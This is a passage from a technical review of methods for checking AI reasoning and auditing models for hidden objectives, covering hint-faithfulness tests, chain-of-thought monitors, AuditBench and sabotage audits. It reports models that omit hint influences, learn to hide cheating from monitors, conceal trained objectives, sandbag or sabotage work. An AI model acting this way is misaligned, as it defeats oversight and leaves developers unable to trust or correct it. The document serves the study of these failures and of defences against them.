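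Besides giving the two roles a shared reward, Shao and colleagues started the generator from a copy of the verifier in each round. From the second round on, they started the verifier from a model that combined both skills. The final system is one model that does both jobs, so if it has learned a false lemma, it may use the lemma when writing a proof and accept it when checking one. The generator's instructions also include the rubric that the verifier uses.

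Human labels provided an outside check at first, but the last two rounds used no human labels. Instead, the system analysed each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check any reported problems. If the meta-verifier confirmed none, the system labelled the proof correct and could use it as an example of a correct proof when training the next verifier. Shao and colleagues say that these labels aligned well with experts' judgements, but give no figures.

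For the hardest problems, the researchers searched for a proof that passed 64 separate checks. If each check had an independent 5% chance of catching a particular error, all 64 would miss it only about 4% of the time. But if the model can't detect the error at all, all 64 checks will miss it.

Searching through many proofs makes shared blind spots more harmful. The system starts with 64 candidate proofs for each problem and revises the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Suppose that on a very hard problem, 1 candidate in 1,000 is correct and 5 in 1,000 contain an error that the verifier can't detect. Even if the verifier rejects all the others, five of every six proofs that pass will be wrong.

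Results that depend on DeepSeekMath-V2's own verifier deserve little weight. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, but the verifier that scored the comparison had also been used to train DeepSeekMath-V2. In another experiment, proofs improved over successive revisions, but the same verifier scored the improvement.

The contest results are much better evidence, because mathematicians graded the proofs and should have noticed if the verifier had mostly been rewarding convincing but invalid proofs. They judged that the system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. Its Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. The proofs for the fully solved problems had passed all 64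 checks, and for the other problems the generator usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

This evidence also has limits. It covers 24 problems, and some of their published solutions may have been in the training data. On IMO-ProofBench, which has another 60 problems, Shao and colleagues describe the graders as "our experts", while the rival systems' scores came from an earlier paper. The test would be stronger if outsiders graded the proofs without knowing which system wrote each one. Experts can also recognise a correct proof of a contest problem, but the researchers hope to use self-checking on open problems, where a shared blind spot would be hardest to notice.

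### Proof checkers as an independent standard

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a PRM can be gamed because it is a learned model, and proposes replacing its judgements with programmatic checks. Some of these checks cover only the structure of a step. For example, they can confirm that a step returned a number, but not that the number was correct.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle are a stricter kind of program for checking mathematics. They accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The proof has to be written in a formal language, so no step can be justified with "clearly" or "it is easy to see". Whether a proof passes doesn't depend on how persuasive it is or which model wrote it, so a generator and a verifier can't get it accepted just by agreeing with each other. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover,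 a system that writes formal proofs, also solved five of the six 2025 Olympiad problems.

A formal proof establishes only the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that this statement matches the original problem. If a translator turns "for every positive integer" into "for some positive integer", the checker may accept a proof of something trivial.

Researchers also use formal tools to label steps for PRMs. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) converts each step of a logic problem into a separate deduction and tests it with Z3, an automatic logic solver. For word problems, it has a language model write formal statements for Isabelle, which brings back the risk of mistranslation. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels from Lean to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language. Formal checkers are a better source of labels than sampled continuations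 or a language model's judgments. But the trained verifier only predicts what the checker would decide, so a generator trained against it could learn to exploit its mistakes.

Researchers could also use the proof checker Lean to measure how reliable DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier is. They could translate a random sample of proofs that passed all 64 checks into Lean and count how many contain a step that can't be repaired. This would estimate how often a passed proof is wrong, which can't be determined from the agreement between generator and verifier.

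Even a perfect checker establishes only that the written proof is sound, not that it is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

### Cascaded information disclosure

Most questions have no formal proof. Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*, propose a standard that works for both multiple-choice questions and word problems. They hold back part of the question, have the model respond to the rest, and test whether its response is good enough to determine the answer.

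Suppose the question is what Newton's third law is about, and the options are inertia, force and acceleration, momentum, and action and reaction. The model first sees the question without the options and writes a free response. A second model, the "projector", then sees only that response and the options. It is told not to solve the problem, but to pick the option that best fits the response. A program compares the chosen option with the answer key.

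Yan and colleagues replace the numbers in word problems with variables. A model that reads "Ana has *x* coins and buys *y* bags of *z* coins" has to produce the formula *x* + *yz*, and a program then puts in the numbers and checks the result.

They tested the projector with explanations that human experts wrote for graduate-level science questions. Six models acting as projectors picked the right option for 95.5% to 99.3% of the explanations. When the same models judged whether each explanation was correct, they accepted 65.6% to 97.3%, even though they could see the right answer. Scores also varied less between projectors than between judges. Matching a response to an option is evidently an easier and more stable task than judging its quality.

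But correct explanations show only how often good reasoning passes. Researchers would also need to give the projector empty or irrelevant responses to find out how often it passes bad reasoning. On four-option questions, a projector that follows its instructions should then be right about 25% of the time. A higher score would mean that it was solving the questions itself.

That baseline matters for Yan and colleagues' main claim, that ordinary tests exaggerate the differences between models. On the hardest science questions, the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 37.4 percentage points under ordinary testing to 12.1 with GPT-4o as the projector. The claim has some support, because ordinary tests often penalise smaller models for badly formatted answers. But the gap would also shrink if the projector's own knowledge contributed to every model's score, or if the new test were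 noisier.

A proof checker rejects an argument whose two errors happen to cancel out, but cascaded disclosure accepts it if it points to the right option. Cascaded disclosure resembles Math-Shepherd's labels here, since both score an intermediate response by the answer it leads to. Unlike a proof checker, it can be used for chemistry or biology, where nobody can write the argument in Lean.

Yan and colleagues suggest using their method as a reward for training models to reason. This would be risky for multiple-choice questions, because a response that just names action and reaction, with no reasoning, would earn full marks. The version with variables is safer, since a model has to produce a formula that gives the right result and can't earn the reward by remembering a number.

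## Planted hints: testing whether written reasoning reports its causes

It is hard to test whether a chain of thought is faithful, because researchers rarely know what produced the answer. One solution is to plant a cause by adding a hint to the question. Researchers check whether the hint changes the model's answer, and then whether the chain of thought mentions it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who in 2023 added biasing features to prompts. Some prompts had a positional pattern in the answers, and others attributed an answer to an authority. These features shifted models' answers on difficult reasoning tasks but rarely appeared in the models' explanations.

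### Counting the answers that a hint changed

Suppose a model answers 100 multiple-choice questions, and for each one a researcher picks a wrong option that the model didn't choose. The researcher asks the questions again, adding a hint for that option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is B". The model now chooses the hinted option on 40 questions. In 12 of those 40 cases, it gives the professor's opinion as a reason in its chain of thought. The simplest faithfulness rate is 12/40, or 30%.

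But some of those answers might have changed anyway, because language models' outputs are partly random. To estimate how many, the researcher asks the questions again without the hint. If the model still gives the changed answer on 10 questions, the hint probably accounts for only about 30 of the 40 changes, and the corrected rate is 12/30, or 40%.

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, write the correction as

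R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁, and score = min(1, *m* / R).

Here p₁ and p₀ are the rates at which the model chooses the hinted option with and without the hint (0.4 and 0.1). R is the minimum share of the hinted answers that the hint accounts for (0.75), and *m* is the share in which the model credits the hint (0.3). The score is 0.3/0.75, or 0.4.

This score may be too high, because it assumes all 12 acknowledgements came from the 30 answers that the hint changed, and some may have come from the other 10. The hint may also have influenced some of those 10, even though the model would have given the same answer without it. So a score below 1 means the model left out some of the hint's influence, but a score of 1 doesn't prove that it reported all of it.

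The calculation also can't identify which 30 answers the hint changed. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines an outcome as caused by an intervention if it occurs with the intervention but wouldn't have occurred without it. Nobody can observe the same run both with and without the hint, so the score describes the set of responses, not any single response.

Researchers also need separate samples of responses for choosing questions and for scoring them. If they keep the questions on which a hint seemed to work and measure its effect with the same responses, they will overestimate it, because some of those questions were selected by chance. That raises R and makes the model look less faithful than it is. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes selecting problems with one set of responses and scoring them with another to avoid this bias.

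### What a planted hint can settle

A planted hint provides an independent standard for checking a model's written reasoning. Researchers know the hint is there, and they can find out whether it influenced the model's answer by comparing answers with and without it. Neither step depends on a theory of reasoning or on the model's own account. A chain of thought that omits an influential hint fails the test, even if it looks convincing.

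The standard covers only one cause, though. A model's explanation could correctly mention the professor and still be made up in every other part. Researchers can also plant only the causes they think of, and Collins's objection about artificial pulses applies here too, since a sentence about a professor may be unlike the biases a model picks up in training. Even among planted hints, results can vary widely. In one experiment that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

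A hint test also can't show whether the written reasoning helped to produce the answer. To study that, researchers have to change the text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes several such experiments. In one, strings of dots worked as well as readable reasoning. In another, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and performance on a formal reasoning task didn't fall. In a third, 30% to 60% of the "thinking steps" in some open models barely affected their answers to mathematics questions.

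Researchers disagree about how far such findings apply to the newest models. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the company's model reasons as a human would, while Kambhampati compares the written reasoning to mumbling that jogs the memory. A hint test can't show which of them is right, because a model could mention every hint and still write a lot of text that has no effect on its answers.

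### How often models acknowledge hints

Anthropic's "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to models trained to write long chains of thought. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers used six kinds of hint:

- Sycophancy: a person, such as a professor, suggests an answer.
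- Consistency: the model appears to have given the answer earlier.
- Visual pattern: a visible mark points to the answer.
- Metadata: the answer appears in data attached to the question.
- Grader hacking: the answer appears in code that supposedly marks the response.
- Unethical information: a message offers an answer that someone obtained without permission.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Young's summary. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards. Models that learned to exploit hints this way mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

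Young then tested 12 models with publicly available weights on 498 questions from the same two sources. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, the rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

These rates don't include the correction for chance. Young counted every change to the hinted option as caused by the hint. He used settings that limit random variation, but adding almost any sentence to a prompt can change a model's answer. Repeating the questions with an irrelevant sentence in place of the hint would show how often this happens.

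Young also searched for keywords and found that models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that the models recognise the influence of hints and systematically suppress mention of it in their answers. That is possible, but a final answer usually leaves out most of the reasoning, so a fairer baseline would be how often other considerations from the chain of thought appear in the answer.

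### Different graders, different rates

A grader still has to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave three graders the same 10,276 cases in which a model had switched to the hinted option. The first was a program that looked for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested". The second used the same patterns, then had three language models vote on the cases that matched none. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer or the model only mentioned it in passing.

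The pattern search rated 74.4% of the cases faithful, the search with the panel 82.6%, and Claude 69.7%. The panel could only raise the rate, because it never saw the cases that the patterns had already accepted. The difference between the panel method and Claude depended heavily on the kind of hint:

| Hint | Cases | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
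| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Unethical information | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grader hacking | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |

On sycophancy hints, the two graders agreed in 56.5% of cases, compared with about 54% expected by chance given their overall acceptance rates. Cohen's kappa was only 0.06. Of the cases where they disagreed, the panel method alone accepted 883 and Claude alone accepted 2.

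Suppose a model writes "The professor suggests B, but let me check", and then argues for B on other grounds. The pattern search accepts this because the model mentioned the professor. A grader looking for reasons might reject it because the model claims to have reached B independently. Either definition can be useful. A bare mention may alert someone looking for improper influence, but it doesn't show that the influence decided the answer.

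The choice of grader can also change which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with the panel method, at 98.9%, and seventh with Claude, at 68.3%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Claude. It had scored 39% in Anthropic's study, which also used different prompts and a different version of the model. Young doesn't claim that any grader is right, and recommends reporting the range of results from several.

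The planted hint can't settle this dispute because it is evidence about what changed the answer, and the dispute is about what counts as reporting that cause. The graders therefore need a separate standard. Researchers could write transcripts that credit a hint, mention it without using it, or leave it out, and then check whether each grader can tell the three kinds apart.

### When the model needs the written reasoning

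In 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues objected that hint tests make chains of thought look less useful for safety than they are. A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, so it can settle on B immediately and then write a justification that leaves out the professor. But a complicated harmful plan may take more steps than a model can work through without writing them down, and then it can't simply omit them. Emmons and colleagues argued that chains of thought become monitorable when a task requires them. Bürger and colleagues report that monitors did almost perfectly in the Emmons team's experiments.

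Bürger and colleagues tested this argument on harder tasks. In one, the language model Qwen3-8B had to assign each patient to one of 10 thyroid conditions using 22 facts, such as age, sex and laboratory results. The researchers counted a case as requiring written reasoning only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. They then removed one fact at a time and compared how often the model diagnosed the patient correctly with and without that fact, using samples of 1,000 responses.

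The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason. The researchers found similar omissions for sex and age in a second medical task, which had 48 possible diseases. These facts belong to realistic patient records, so Collins's objection is weaker here than against a sentence about a professor.

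The model had to write in order to reach a diagnosis, so the text couldn't have been a justification for one it had already reached. But it might have needed the text for something else, such as converting laboratory values, and added the effect of the patient's sex at the end. To check, the researchers took chains of thought that the model had written without the fact in the question and stopped each one where the model settled on a diagnosis. They then added the fact to the question while keeping the model's internal state from the earlier text fixed. Adding the patient's sex had only about 7% of its usual effect, and adding the thyroxine entry had about 14%. So these facts mostly affected the diagnosis through the written reasoning, even though the model didn't credit them there.

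This is good evidence against the claim that necessary reasoning is always monitorable, but weaker evidence about long, deliberate plans. A patient's sex might slightly shift how a model interprets many test results without any step being about sex, whereas a plan to sabotage a program needs steps about the sabotage. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work when a model has to spend enough consecutive steps on what the monitor is meant to detect, and they think Emmons and colleagues probably tested such cases.

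The researchers' own tests used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters. The researchers also assumed that a fact is a key influence if it raises the rate of correct diagnoses by more than eight percentage points, which someone could reasonably dispute. The grading is less of a concern, because the grader had to distinguish facts the model used from facts it merely repeated, and it agreed with 93% to 95% of the researchers' labels.

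### OpenAI's monitorability tests

In December 2025, Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published "Monitoring Monitorability", which defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of a model's actions. Monitorability is a more practical question than faithfulness, because a monitor may still detect cheating from a chain of thought that misreports many details.

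*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes three kinds of test from the researchers' work. The monitor in these tests sees the chain of thought and some context but not the final answer. Intervention tests are hint tests, in which the monitor must detect the influence of something the researchers added. Process tests check whether the text reveals steps the model needed, such as a theorem it used in a mathematics problem. Outcome-property tests check whether the text predicts a property of the response, such as whether the model's code cheats on its task.

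The main metric, g-mean², is the monitor's sensitivity multiplied by its specificity, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains:

g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of other cases correctly cleared).

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). One that flags everything catches all the cheating but scores 0, because it clears no honest work. For hint tests, the sensitivity includes the correction for chance.

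Bürger and colleagues kept the corrected sensitivity but dropped specificity. They argue that comparing runs with and without a fact usually can't identify responses that the fact didn't influence, since the fact may have influenced a response that ended in a different answer. They acknowledge that, without specificity, a model could get a perfect score by claiming that every fact influenced it.

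According to the business publication Inc. Russia, OpenAI also found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computation, so a developer that wants cheaper answers has a reason to choose the model that is harder to monitor.

### When the monitor helps to set the reward

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that monitors reading the chain of thought could reliably catch models cheating on coding tasks. But penalising a model in training whenever the monitor catches it can destroy the evidence the monitor relies on.

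Suppose a model earns one point for passing a coding test and loses one if the monitor finds a plan to cheat. If it cheats, it earns 0 if it writes down the plan and 1 if it doesn't, the same as for solving the problem honestly. Training can therefore teach the model to stop cheating or to stop writing about it, and the monitor's approval can't show which it learned.

Training could greatly weaken the evidence that a chain of thought provides. Suppose that before training, a monitor finds no sign of cheating in the chain of thought for 95% of honest runs and 10% of cheating runs. Finding no sign is then strong evidence of honesty, with a likelihood ratio of 9.5. If training raises the figure for cheating runs to 90%, the ratio falls to about 1.06, and finding no sign is almost no evidence of honesty.

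OpenAI's earlier research showed that rewarding the chain of thought could make it misleading. OpenAI therefore has a policy of not grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, so it hides them from the automated graders that help set rewards. In May 2026, OpenAI reported in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that a new detection system had found that graders saw them in parts of the training of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear fall in monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

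Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The monitorability score stayed fairly constant during the affected training, which is moderately strong evidence against a large effect, but the score could miss a narrow one. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training runs. If the model had mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of those, and the grader had always penalised it, the penalties would have affected only about 15 in every million training runs. Given the amount of training, those penalties might still have taught the model to stop mentioning such goals without changing anything the monitorability tests measure. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

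Anthropic made a similar mistake, exposing chains of thought in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood warns that preventing these accidents may not be enough, because rewards for a model's answers can also change how it writes its chain of thought. New models may also inherit misleading habits when developers train them on text from older ones.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's researchers have studied why reasoning became less visible over several generations of models. Inc. Russia reports that they cite models' greater ability to solve hard problems without writing out the steps, model design, training methods and efforts to save computation. All of these factors can be present even if no one grades the chain of thought.

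Monitorability scores can lose some of their independence even if they are never used in the reward. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). These evaluations help to spot problems, but a developer that tries many training methods and keeps the one with the highest score may select for doing well on those particular tests. Rewarding models for acknowledging planted hints would create the same problem more directly, because a model might learn to mention any sentence that looks like a hint. To check for this, the developer could keep some kinds of hint out of training and use them only in the final test. It could also test whether the model acknowledges the influence of ordinary facts, such as a patient's sex, which it is unlikely to recognise as a test.

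## Auditing games: looking for an objective someone else planted

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a hidden objective into a model, and another group tries to find it. As with a hint planted in a question, the first group knows the right answer and can check the investigators' conclusions against it. But here the planted cause is in the model's weights, and the investigators don't know what they are looking for.

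### A model trained to please its graders

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described one such game in "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" (2025). Their model's objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, the models that score replies during training. For example, if it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, it would add chocolate whether or not it suited the dish.

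*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages in which Marks's group trained their model, and repeats them with the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Marks's group first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases, such as a preference for film recommendations or needless decimal places. They then used example replies and reinforcement learning to make the model exploit the biases and hide its objective. Finally, they trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective.

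A planted objective can serve as an answer key only if the model has learned it, and a model that adds chocolate to recipes might have learned only a habit. To test for the objective, Marks's group left five of the biases out of the later training. A model that aims to please reward models would still act on those five, because it had read about them in the documents, while a model with only a collection of separate habits would have no reason to. In the replication, the second stage made Llama exploit the five untrained biases more often, as well as the trained ones. A simpler training method didn't have this effect, so a model could fail this test.

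### What the four teams found

Marks's group gave the model to four teams who didn't know its objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That paper doesn't specify what access each team had or which evidence was decisive, so this result alone can't show whether any team needed to look inside the model.

Marks's group obtained some information with two black-box methods that take the model out of the assistant's role, in which it had learned to conceal its objective. The model revealed something about reward model biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it continued a text about an assistant's strange behaviour. In the replication, however, both methods almost always failed after the concealment training. Whether investigators need internal analysis may therefore depend on how thoroughly the model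 was trained to conceal its objective.

Some evidence suggests that internal analysis helped AI investigators. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent played the same game with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. It found the objective in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early idea, so the researchers pooled the findings of many agents, which raised the success rate to 42%. They report that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. But they had used this game to develop the agent, so its scores may be too high. The agent struggled in ways that people don't, such as losing track during a long investigation, so people might not need the same tools.

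### Why the investigators must not know the answer

Investigators who choose the objective themselves can pick one that suits their methods. Even if someone else chooses it, investigators who know what it is will find ambiguous evidence clearer than it is. Keeping investigators blind to the objective prevents both problems.

In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that was active where their model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or writing a needless decimal. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to scientific and technical text, including chemistry terms, and sometimes to text about machine learning. Someone who knew the objective could see why the feature mattered, but an investigator who didn't might have dismissed it as a chemistry feature. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether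 the feature would have helped a blind team.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a blind game that the investigators lost. They warn that success with new methods after the answer is revealed is weak evidence that the investigators could have won.

Blinding limits people to playing each game once. AI agents can start afresh as often as needed, so researchers can use them to compare tools over hundreds of runs.

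### AuditBench: 56 models and 14 behaviours

AuditBench is a set of models for such comparisons. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One model flatters every user, one becomes defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, one subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests, and one gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of fourteen behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on transcripts in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to admit to the behaviour. The weaker method had models imitate replies that did not reveal it, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. These combinations produced 56 models. When they released the models, the researchers reported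 that before the concealment training, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained ones on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers gave it one further tool at a time. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and another language model decided whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools:

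| Tools | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside any conversation. In user sampling, it writes the user's message. In prefilling, the investigator writes the start of the model's reply. All three are black-box methods. The helper is a second language model that writes up to 100 varied prompts at once. Without it, the three methods scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat alone.

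Five of the tools were white-box, including sparse autoencoders and two kinds of steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the activations. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on the matching transcript-trained models. On models with the stronger concealment, the agent did three to four points worse with these tools than with chat alone.

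The researchers tuned the tools on 12 of the 28 models with the weaker concealment and on none with the stronger. This gave the tools an advantage on the first group, which may explain part of this pattern.

The best tool, text completion, also had an advantage on document-trained models because it has them produce raw text, which is what they were trained on. With a helper, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on these models, but it gave only modest gains on transcript-trained models with the weaker concealment. On transcript-trained models with the stronger concealment, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of these models best represents the difficulty of auditing future systems, so the overall ranking of tools depends on an arbitrary mixture of models.

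A baseline is also important because an agent with ten guesses may sometimes be right by luck, especially about common behaviours such as flattery. Running the agent on the unaltered Llama and checking its guesses against the 14 behaviours would show how often this happens. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the agent's success rates don't show how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model.

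### When a useful tool doesn't help the investigator

White-box tools helped a lot in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained version with the weaker concealment. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8, because the active features concerned regulation and criticism of government, which led it to ask about AI policy. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But internal access wasn't necessary, since the agent succeeded in 15 runs with text completion and in 15 with prefilling with a helper.

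In other cases, the tools produced good evidence but the agent failed to use it, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. In one test, they gave a language model each tool's output and the planted behaviour, and asked whether the output would point an investigator towards that behaviour. The agent wasn't told the behaviour and had to infer it from the output. For a model that cheats on programming tasks by hardcoding the expected test results, the autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. Those features look like an obvious clue to anyone who already knows the behaviour, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

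The agent also neglected some tools. It never used text completion in two thirds of the runs where it had that tool without a helper. Other tools misled it. Steering towards honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent wasted time investigating. Petri's reports helped it recognise models that defer to users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, against 17 with chat alone), but made it much worse at recognising the model that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, against 60). It relied on the reports and explored less for itself.

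A low score with a white-box tool can therefore mean either that the tool found nothing or that the agent couldn't interpret what it found. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

### Networks built to contain a known algorithm

Researchers who build an auditing game know what they trained the model to do, but not which of its activations produce that behavior. If an investigator claims that a particular feature represents the objective, they can't verify this just by knowing what the objective is. To check claims about mechanisms, researchers need networks whose inner workings they already know.

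*Tracr* (2023) presents a tool that compiles readable code into the weights of a transformer. Researchers can apply an interpretability method to that transformer and check whether the method recovers the program. But these networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two features share the same neurons, so a method that works well on them may fail on trained networks.

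Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, addressed this by training 86 small transformers to follow known algorithms. Most of the algorithms came from Tracr programs. The researchers assigned each step to a particular part of the network and started from the same swap-based training that Sutter and colleagues used to plant their algorithms. That training has a loophole. A network meant to compute 3*x* + 2 could pass every swap in the assigned parts while other parts also affected its answers. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped activations in the unassigned parts too, and penalised the network if its output changed:

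total loss = error on ordinary runs + error after assigned swaps + *w* × error after unassigned swaps,

where *w* sets the weight of the new penalty. They trained the 16 main networks until both kinds of swap had the right result every time on validation inputs. Because they had fixed the assigned parts in advance, no flexible map could produce the match. The penalty applies only to inputs from the task, however, so the unassigned parts might still matter on other inputs.

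The weights of these networks are much closer to those of ordinarily trained networks than Tracr's are. In tests on these networks, ACDC clearly beat node-based subnetwork probing at finding the parts of a network that perform a task. Earlier evidence had left that comparison unsettled.

Tracr and InterpBench can show that an explanation names the wrong part of a network, which AuditBench can't. But most of their networks do one small task that the investigator already knows, so they don't test whether anyone could discover an unexpected aim in a large language model.

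### Traces left by narrow training

The main objection to auditing games is that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this on 33 models that researchers had trained for one narrow purpose, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model on 10,000 random texts, before and after the narrow training, and calculated the average change in its activations at each of the first five tokens:

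**δ**ⱼ = average of (**h**ⱼ after training − **h**ⱼ before training).

Although the texts were unrelated to the training, the difference often revealed what the training was about. When the researchers added the difference to the activations of a model trained to love cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

They then gave this information to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent could ask the model up to five questions, and it identified the broad purpose of the training in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 questions but no access to the activations did so in 39%. For finer details, the rates were 30% and 1%.

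Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by always leaning slightly towards baking. In line with this, removing the difference made models worse at predicting the baking texts and other narrow training data, but made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text. Training for general conversation, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none.

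AuditBench's results partly fit the objection. Some of its models were trained on transcripts, and half of those transcripts were ordinary conversations, which should weaken the traces. White-box tools barely helped with these models, but helped more with models trained on documents about a single behaviour. However, the difference between transcripts and documents as training text could also explain this result.

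The objection also has a limit, because planted behaviours can be harder to find in one respect. The creators of these games train the model to deny its faults, which ordinary developers don't usually do. Auditors using chat alone failed in nearly two thirds of AuditBench runs, despite any traces the planting left. If planted behaviours are easier to find than natural ones, failures like these are stronger evidence about how audits would do on natural behaviours than successes are.

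### More realistic test models

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text into the training as possible. With equal amounts of narrow and unrelated text, none of their agents reached an average grade above 2 out of 5, where 2 roughly means naming the broad subject. But mixing also weakened what some models learned, so researchers have to check that the behaviour is still there.

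In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used records of real work at Anthropic instead of invented prompts. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage that work and included two harmless versions as controls. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor, who knew to look for sabotage but not which models did it, then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time.

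The automated agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when combining thousands of conversations. Treutlein and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't train the models to hide their sabotage, and that it spread to unrelated coding work, which made it easier to find. But the controls behaved worse than released Claude models, which made them harder to tell from the saboteurs.

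Researchers can also let the problem develop by itself during training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* argues that a test model should come from a plausible training history, since its internal representations are then more likely to match those of the models people worry about. Its example is misbehaviour that emerges when a model learns to exploit its rewards. This makes the test more realistic, but researchers no longer know exactly what the model has learned, so they have a less certain answer to mark the investigators against.

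### Evidence about ordinary models

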